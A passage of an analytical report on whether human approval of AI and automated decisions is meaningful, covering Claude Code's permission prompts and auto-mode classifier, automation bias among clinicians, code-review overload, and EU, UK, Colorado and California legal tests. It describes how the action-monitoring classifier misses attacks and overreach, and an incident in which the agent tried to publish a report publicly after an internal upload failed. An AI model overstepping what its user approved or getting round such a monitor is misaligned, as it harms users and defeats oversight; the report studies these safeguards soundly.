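The largest test of such approvals comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users before running most commands. Anthropic has since built "auto mode", in which a separate model, called a classifier, checks each action, blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and lets the rest run. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the company's evidence.

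A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

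The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped, each stopped alone, and neither stopped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
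| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses, but the testers caught only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the decline, but not most of the misses, since testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have brought the habit of approving commands from their ordinary work.

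The experiment has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in interrupting users less. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have looked less closely than a developer would at a command that could delete her company's database. But people who know they are being watched usually take more care.

Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result doesn't show whether one person in seven reads everything or everybody reads one prompt in seven. An organisation could fix the first problem by choosing its reviewers better, but would have to change the task to fix the second. The fall from 17% to 5% is also a comparison between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

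Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in this experiment. It measured this separately for the classifier when it introduced it. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. So the classifier doesn't seem to achieve its catch rate by blocking everything.

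Evidence from real use also supports this, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

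### What users reject

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence that they approve by habit, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

The 39% does not measure how often users catch dangerous steps, because nobody planted such steps in the plans to see whether users would find them. A user who rejects a plan may simply prefer a different approach, and a long plan gives her more to disagree with than a single command does.

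The contrast shows that people using the same product will refuse when they are asked about something they can judge. A user knows what she wants built, even if she can't tell whether a particular shell command is safe. She also sees the plan before work begins, when a refusal leads to a better plan rather than a stalled task. Yet according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products ask users to approve a raw command on a single line and keep their most informative displays for plans and file edits.

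Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to interrupting the agent as it works. In Anthropic's usage data, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, they let more sessions run without step-by-step approval than new users do, but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

Approving a plan doesn't make the later actions safe, though. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. No sensible plan would have included that step. A classifier blocked it and asked the user what to do. Plan approval therefore needs a second check that the agent stays within what the user approved.

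### When the answer is already on the screen

A reviewer can accept or refuse an agent's command. With a diagnostic system, she could have worked out the answer herself, so researchers can compare her decisions with and without the system's answer.

In an experiment on knee injuries, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 patients' MRI scans twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. The clinicians saw how confident the AI was in each diagnosis. Before starting, they had seen examples of its mistakes and been told not to rely on it completely.

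The AI raised clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across the 8,000 readings, it corrected 833 mistakes, but 132 times a clinician who had been right alone adopted the AI's wrong answer. The AI did more good than harm overall, but these 132 cases made up 45.5% of the mistakes that remained. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it, the clinician switched to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

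The AI misled specialists as well as trainees. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them, so asking reviewers whether they approve outputs by habit is unlikely to reveal much.

The effect was larger in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In it, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had actually written the suggestions, making the first 10 correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

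| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group missed more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. A real product with a 30% error rate would soon lose its users' trust, so these figures don't predict what would happen in a clinic. They do show that ten correct suggestions can be enough to lead reviewers to accept a wrong one.

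*AI bias may impair accuracy*, a report on this experiment from RSNA, a society of radiologists, suggests showing users how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The knee clinicians had confidence figures and some instruction, and the AI still misled them. Those measures may reduce automation bias, but they don't remove it.

### Code review as output doubled

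Reviewers in laboratory studies have a fixed number of cases, but at work AI can increase the number of cases much faster than an organisation can add reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

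By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The company's total volume had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
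| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but her approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of attention to give, and to have approved the extra work without giving it any.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say. Reviewers also don't appear to have approved AI-written code without scrutiny because they trusted it. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. The pressure on reviewers came more from the volume of changes than from misplaced trust in AI.

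The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which could mean that the lost reviews had never caught much. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reversals don't capture security holes, outages or code that nobody understands any more, which can take longer to appear than the study lasted.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories for open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so it may come from a few prolific people. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

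### Fewer prompts, and prompts that state the consequence

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that review articles mostly recommend remedies for habitual approval without assessing how well they work, although individual experiments have tested some of them.

The obvious remedy is to ask people less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the 10 actions that a model had flagged, which included all 7 that went beyond the task. The third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending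 information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Saw only flagged actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Cutting the number of prompts by more than 40% didn't make people better at using their veto. The people who wrote rules did worst, mainly because they put off the decision. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Having written a rule may have made them feel protected.

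People have little time to tire over a day of 18 actions, so Yan's experiment can't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts in longer sessions. Some of the excessive actions were also harmless, such as telephoning the airport, which nearly everyone allowed. But the result is consistent with the Claude Code testers' poor performance early in their sessions. Asking fewer questions isn't enough if people still can't see why an answer matters.

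Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied what the prompt showed reviewers. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows what the file contains. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

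| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

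Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging the same facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people in each group, the 95% interval for that difference runs from a 20-point reduction in wrong approvals to a 4-point increase. The better prompts also took about twice as long to judge as the shortest one, which is practical for an organisation making 10 decisions a day, but not 300.

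Half of the requests in this experiment were forbidden, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. People might not read the longer prompts as carefully if only one request in 1,000 were forbidden. That is a reason to reduce the number of prompts as well as improve them. The evidence supports grouping routine steps into one larger decision, such as approving a plan or releasing a finished file, and telling the reviewer plainly what will happen if they approve it.

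### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers can't simply adopt a model's judgement if they have to record their own first. This is a simple form of "cognitive forcing", which makes people engage with a problem before accepting a suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI, as *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts. Asking for the reviewer's judgement first also produces the before-and-after record needed to measure how much each opinion influences the other.

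The drawback of judging every case first is that the reviewer has to do the whole task and would lose much of the time the AI saves. The knee clinicians took 14.0 seconds per scan without the AI and 9.4 seconds with it. The reviewer would also lose some of the 833 corrections if she kept a wrong first answer.

It may be better to hide the model's answer only where it is likely to mislead. The knee researchers identified a range of uncertain AI outputs in which clinicians were more accurate without help. Using the answers they already had, without running a third round, they estimated that withholding the AI's diagnosis when it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. Another simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding predictions helps when the human is more accurate than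 the model, but showing all of them works better when the model is more accurate.

This remedy suits diagnoses, grades and eligibility decisions, where reviewers can reach their own answer, but not an agent's commands, because a user has no independent answer to "may I run this script?". The nearest equivalent is for the user to set limits before the agent starts, but those limits need to be firm. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask", which left the decision for later.

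### Sending people only the risky cases

Sending reviewers only the riskiest commands can make reading them worth the time. Suppose software selects the riskiest 5% of commands, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer now reads 50 of every 1,000 and spends about 17 extra minutes for each dangerous command she sees, instead of five hours.

Claude Code already sorts actions this way. Reading files needs no approval. Editing files inside the project needs none either, because the user can inspect and undo the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the classifier. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

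Reviewers never see the cases that routing misses. When Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. An organisation should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of unflagged cases and count how many should have been flagged.

It should also tell the reviewer why a case was sent to her. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only flagged actions approved 46% of the excessive ones, but their prompts carried the same neutral description as everyone else's. A reviewer who doesn't know that an action was flagged has little reason to treat it differently.

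In the study *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of programmers used AI to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. This is a reasonable response to overload, but a model may then influence both what the code contains and which parts a person reads.

### Seeded errors, reasons and rotation

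Seeded errors may also keep a reviewer alert by making faults less rare. If an organisation plants faults in 2% of commands, she meets one about every 50 commands, so she regularly finds something when she reads carefully. The Claude Code experiment used a single planted command to measure people, so it doesn't show whether repeated planting would keep them alert. An organisation can test this by planting faults for some teams and not others, then auditing both.

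Many review systems ask for an explanation only when the reviewer objects. This makes agreeing with the model less work than disagreeing, just as the Korean rule that judges explain only their departures from the jury makes it less work to follow the jury. Asking for reasons for approvals too would remove the imbalance. In a hiring experiment, *Check the box!* found that how thoroughly people verified an AI's preselection of candidates affected the quality of their decisions, which supports any rule that makes them verify more.

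Reviewers who must type a reason 100 times a day soon write "looks fine". Requiring a written reason is more practical for serious decisions and a random sample of routine ones. The form can also require a fact that only someone who had read the case would know, such as which files a command will delete.

Rotation is a common recommendation for tired reviewers. It has some support, since the testers' catch rate fell during long sessions and busy airport screeners showed a similar decline. But rotation does little if reviewers perform poorly even at the start of a shift. If fresh testers catch only 17% of dangerous commands, replacing them every few minutes can't raise the rate much above 17%.

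A better use of rotation may be to move people between reviewing and doing the work themselves. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes and settle borderline cases. The workshops didn't test whether this caught more errors, but people who still do the task themselves surely know better where the mistakes will be.

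### Whether software should replace the reviewer

If a classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and a person catches 14%, there may be little reason to keep the person as a reviewer. Other companies have drawn a similar conclusion. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding-tool company Cursor, argue that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, and describe an automated reviewer that lets the agent ask for approval less often.

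Removing approval prompts for routine commands is right. A prompt that people approve without reading offers almost no protection, and it lets a company blame the user who clicked. Keeping it just to have a human in the loop would make the system less safe.

The argument doesn't apply to every decision, because the experiment compared the classifier with inattentive people. Anthropic says that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves each action carefully, and that the classifier shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. When it made auto mode the default, the company again advised users to review such changes themselves. For a change to a hospital's records system, the classifier should be compared with an expert who has an hour to study the change, and nobody in the experiment was in that position.

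A classifier also makes the same mistake for everyone who uses it, which an attacker can exploit. The safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks against Anthropic's classifier, and its miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower, but an attacker needs only one attack that works.

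The classifier's mistakes on real cases also show where people are still needed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Better technical knowledge would not settle what the user meant. Only she knows, so the system should ask her about the consequence: "This will permanently overwrite your colleagues' work. Did you intend that?"

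### What people should still decide

People should decide what the agent is for and what it must never touch, approve the plan for any substantial task, and make the final decision on irreversible actions that would do serious harm. There are few enough of these decisions for a person to review each one carefully, and the person's own knowledge is a better guide to them than the software's output.

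The organisation also has to decide how cautious the classifier should be, which is the same value judgement as setting the break-even ratio for a human veto. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check of the flagged actions cuts wrong blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the slower check prevents about 800 wrong blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through. That trade-off may be good for someone writing a website but terrible for someone running a power station.

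Finally, people have to keep testing the classifier. Anthropic collected its 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. If users stop reviewing actions, refusals will become rarer, and the company will lose one of its best sources of evidence about what the classifier gets wrong. It can replace that evidence by paying a few experts to review a random sample of sessions slowly, with some faults planted to check that the experts are still reading.

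## Meeting the legal tests of meaningful human review

A software company can decide how much to rely on its reviewers, but an employer that uses software to reject job applicants, or a bank that uses it to refuse loans, may have to convince a regulator or a court that a person really took part in the decision. The European Union, Britain, Colorado and California all have legal duties that apply only to automated decisions, or apply to them more strictly than to decisions made by a person. Each therefore has to distinguish the two, and none treats a reviewer's job title as enough to show that a person decided.

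### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

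The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of the process, whether or not that person does anything. In joint guidelines in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a decision is still automated if someone routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result. For the review to count, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

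Uber failed a legal test of meaningful human review in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. The company had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court considered their involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. Only Uber could have supplied evidence about its own reviewers, so a company that wants to rely on human review should collect such evidence before anyone sues.

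A reviewer at a later stage may not help either. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the score to banks. A rejected loan applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in case C-634/21, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost every case where the score is too low. The Court was also concerned that, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not get an explanation of their score. The bank doesn't know how the credit agency calculates it, and the agency would not have to explain it.

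"Draws strongly" describes what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, and the Court set no percentage for it. To test whether its loan officers draw strongly on a score, a bank could have them assess a random sample of applications before seeing the score, then count how often it changes their answers. The rate at which officers agree with the score wouldn't settle the question.

### A button and someone allowed to press it

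The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations build and run high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

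The two articles guarantee a formal power but don't specify how long a reviewer should have for each case or how many errors she should catch. The Claude Code testers had a button that would stop a dangerous command, but most approved the command. An organisation could probably show training records and an override button even if its reviewers performed just as badly.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. The second check adds protection only if the two people make different errors. Two officers who both start from the machine's suggested match may make the same mistake.

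### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if no "meaningful human involvement" went into it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). The article doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations listing cases that do or don't qualify.

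British organisations can generally automate a decision that does not use sensitive data, such as health records, if they tell the person about it and let her make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention. An employer therefore has less reason to pretend that somebody reviewed the software's choices. But more people will have to ask for a human review after the decision, when the job may have gone to somebody else.

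In recruitment, it can be hard to tell whether a person or the software made the decision. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, published the results of its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. It recommended making sure that recruiters don't use scores for a candidate's "fit" to make automated decisions if the tool was not designed for that. A supplier may sell such a score as advice, but whether the decision is automated depends on how a busy recruiter uses it. If 1,000 people apply and she carefully reviews only the 20 with the highest scores, the software has rejected the other 980.

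### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to an automated tool that "materially influences" a decision about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential public services. This means the tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general adopted rules to implement it on 19 November 2026. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

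It is hard to prove that a score affected an outcome, and even the recruiter may not know whether it did. The adopted rules solve this with a presumption, which Staney (2026) quotes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a hiring decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The employer then has to show that the output did not materially influence the decision.

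The rules illustrate this with a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies even to her, because she saw the score while deciding. She can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If she hires the person at the top of a ranked list without looking at anything else, she has no evidence to rebut it.

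Staney reports that an employer can use the following evidence about the person who decided:

- She independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- She had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so.
- She had the authority to conduct her own review.
- She had the expertise to understand the subject.
- The decision was not consistent with the output.

Time is the item most employers will struggle with. Staney, who writes about recruiting, points out that companies bought these tools to help recruiters get through candidates faster, and that the speed can now count against them. An employer that gives a recruiter an hour to review 120 applications allows 30 seconds for each, which won't look like independent analysis even if her job description grants her "full discretion."

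The last item on the list needs careful handling. A manager who hires someone the tool ranked near the bottom evidently didn't just follow the tool. But if managers learn that disagreeing with the tool helps the company's lawyers, some will disagree just to have it on record. Green saw the same danger in treating frequent agreement as suspicious. The employer should record disagreements without setting a target for them.

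### The first view that the state could have required

Colorado considered a stricter standard that would have required employers to have evidence closer to a measurement of the output's influence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, set out two options. The stricter one would have exempted an output only if its effect on the outcome was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". An employer could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before the output was available, or never saw the output.

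Under the more lenient option, an output could count as minor if other information played a significantly larger role. The suggested evidence was mostly about the decision-maker's independent review, authority and understanding. The department's October draft took this option. Crenshaw (2026) supported that choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

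A judgement recorded before a manager sees the tool's score shows what her own answer was, whereas evidence of her time, authority and expertise shows only that she could have reached one. If she rated a candidate 4 out of 10 from his work samples, saw that the tool gave him 9 and then hired him, the record shows that the tool influenced her, though she might sincerely deny it. If her rating stayed the same after she saw the score, the employer has much better evidence than a statement that she considered everything. Employers can still keep such records, and according to Crenshaw the October draft accepted "other contemporaneous evidence" as a rebuttal.

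The presumption only determines whether the law covers an employer's tool. An employer that can't rebut it has not broken the law, but must notify people and offer them certain rights. Suppose an employer scores 500 applicants and rejects 490. Giving all 500 a documented ten-minute review would take about 83 hours. If the employer instead accepts that the law covers its tool, and 5% of the rejected applicants request a half-hour review, those reviews will take about 12 hours. The employer must also send notices and answer requests for information, but software can do much of that. Many employers will presumably accept that the law covers their tools, so Colorado's law may produce more reviews after a rejection than before one.

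### Review on request

A person who receives an unfavourable decision from a covered tool can ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide to the extent commercially reasonable. Under the bill, as the state Senate amended it in May 2026, the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must be trained, must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations, the types of data it uses and the main factors behind its output.

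According to Staney, the adopted rules require the employer to explain the tool's role within 30 days of the rejection. The employer then has 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review. This keeps the reviewer from adopting a second machine's opinion, but it also prevents her from using a tool that might find an error she would miss.

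The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, covered the reviewer's independence in more detail than most laws do. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Upper management could not steer the reviewer's decision, and the company had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The reviewer's reply had to give reasons specific to the evidence, not a general description of how the system works. These provisions were proposals, and businesses were still objecting to the human-review rule in October, but the provisions are a good model for any organisation that wants its reviewers to disagree when they should.

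The draft defined a meaningful review as one that "could change the Adverse Outcome", nearly the opposite of rubber-stamping. In one example, a landlord's software predicts that a tenant is unlikely to pay rent, partly because of past rule violations. Its data doesn't show that investigations cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the software again on the same data would be pointless, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's new evidence herself.

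Another example requires less of the reviewer. A shop's system refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer finds that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. Under the draft, she could confirm the refusal without examining any other evidence. This is reasonable if the threshold is sensible and the score is correct. But if the customer thinks the threshold treats people like him unfairly, the reviewer would check only the software and not consider his own circumstances.

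How many people get a review depends on what counts as "commercially reasonable." The draft listed factors such as the harm, whether it was reversible, the cost of the review and the size of the company. It presumed a review was reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing, unless the company proved otherwise with specific evidence. This resembles the cost ratio for a veto, except that the company would have to justify its figure to the state.

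### Whether Colorado can enforce the rules

Colorado cannot enforce any of this yet. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI sued in April 2026 over the AI law that the new one replaced. Staney reports that a court order in the case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, and that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December.

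Enforcement will be fairly mild even if the state wins. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give a company 60 days to correct any violation that can be fixed. The law gives people no new right to sue over a review they think was a sham. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Florida's judges changed their behaviour when a higher court began reversing them, but it is hard to see what would make a Colorado employer change if its reviews are merely careless.

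### California's narrower net

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they leave out many of the tools that Colorado covers. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only where a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business decides without "human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must:

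- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The hiring manager in Colorado's example would probably pass this test, and her employer would then fall outside California's rules on automated decisions. Colorado's law presumptively covers the same employer until the employer produces evidence. Unlike Colorado, California also exempts most smaller businesses. A business that California covers must generally let people opt out of automation or appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision.

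SB 947, a 2026 California bill about automated systems at work, requires human corroboration for discipline and dismissal, so the employer needs support for the system's output from another source. Its predecessor, SB 7, which the governor vetoed in 2025, listed material a reviewer might gather, including managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses.

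Requiring corroboration has an advantage over a general duty to review, because an outsider can check whether the corroborating evidence exists. But a reviewer who sets out to corroborate an accusation may look only for evidence that supports it, and nearly every personnel file contains something unflattering. The employer should also have her record what she found in the worker's favour.

### The tests compared

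| Test | Authority | Information | Time | Independence | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 and guidelines | Can change the decision | All the relevant data | Not specified | Must actually influence the result | The organisation has to show real involvement. |
| EU, AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Can disregard, override or reverse an output | The system's abilities and limits | Not specified | Awareness of automation bias | Technical documents and logs |
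| UK, Article 22A | Not specified, but involvement must be "meaningful" | Not specified | Not specified | Depends partly on how far profiling produced the decision | No particular record |
| Colorado, rebutting the presumption | Can conduct her own review | Substantial information besides the output | The time reasonably necessary | Independent review or analysis | The employer needs evidence about the person who decided. |
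| Colorado, review on request | Can approve, modify or override | Primary evidence, and how the system works | A 45-day limit, but no minimum | No defaulting to the output, and no help from AI | Records showing compliance, for at least three years |
| California, privacy regulations | Can make or change the decision | The output and other relevant information | Not specified | Her own analysis | No particular record |

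Nearly all of these tests require the reviewer to have authority, and only one directly addresses whether she has enough time. This is probably the wrong emphasis, because without enough time she can't learn enough to use her authority. An organisation can easily grant authority in a policy document at no cost until somebody uses it, but it must pay for the reviewer's time in every case. None of the tests requires an organisation to find out how many errors its reviewers catch.

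### Overreach or loophole

Business groups object most strongly to Colorado's presumption. In the October draft, the presumption applied when the decision-maker had reviewed the tool's output and the outcome was consistent with that output. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption also covers a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool.

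The argument is right that agreement with an accurate tool doesn't prove influence, since a competent reviewer who ignores the tool completely will still agree with it in most cases. But the adopted presumption, as Staney describes it, applies once the reviewer sees the output, and the employer can rebut it. The employer also controls the evidence. A rejected applicant can't know how long the manager spent on his file, so if he or the state had to prove influence, they would almost always fail. Making the employer produce the record is reasonable, provided that a modest record from an honest review is enough to rebut the presumption.

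Crenshaw also says that the presumption weakens the incentive to review decisions at all. That would be true if the employer could never rebut it. But under the current rules, a real review lets the employer escape the law's duties, although it may cost more than complying with them.

On review requests, Crenshaw contends that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. The bill's definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the AI's output. Crenshaw's complaint about cost is stronger, since the state published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Crenshaw also asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the obligations. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that other business groups also told the October hearing there was too little time.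 An employer that has never recorded how its recruiters decide can't design a good review procedure in six weeks, and a rushed procedure is likely to be just a form to fill in.

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted Colorado to tighten its threshold and pointed to California's. A single standard across states would be cheaper to follow. But under California's test, a company can avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. The company is also the first to judge whether that reviewer is good enough, so companies would gain most by adding the cheapest kind of reviewer.

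Advocates wanted stronger rules in Colorado. EPIC, a privacy organisation, filed joint comments with two consumer and children's groups and testified at the hearing. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough, and that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. A reviewer can do little with only a request to look again. Thornhill also proposes keeping records of what reviewers actually considered.

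The biggest loophole may be the exclusion in Colorado's law for tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review of administrative processing. A summary can decide a case as surely as a score. If a language model condenses a tenant's file into five lines and omits the finding that cleared him, the housing officer will probably refuse him and believe she made up her own mind. The law would apply if the tool also scored or recommended, but a company could remove the score and keep a summary that leads to the same answer. An organisation should therefore treat summaries as outputs that need review, and have someone compare a sample of them with the full files.

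### Whether documented reviews will be better reviews

Having to prove that human review is meaningful could improve it, mainly by changing what managers pay for. Staney observes that recruiting departments have always tracked how fast people work but never how they decide. A company that needs evidence that its reviewers had enough time has to work out how many cases a person can read in a day. That calculation may lead the company to hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases or admit that the software decides.

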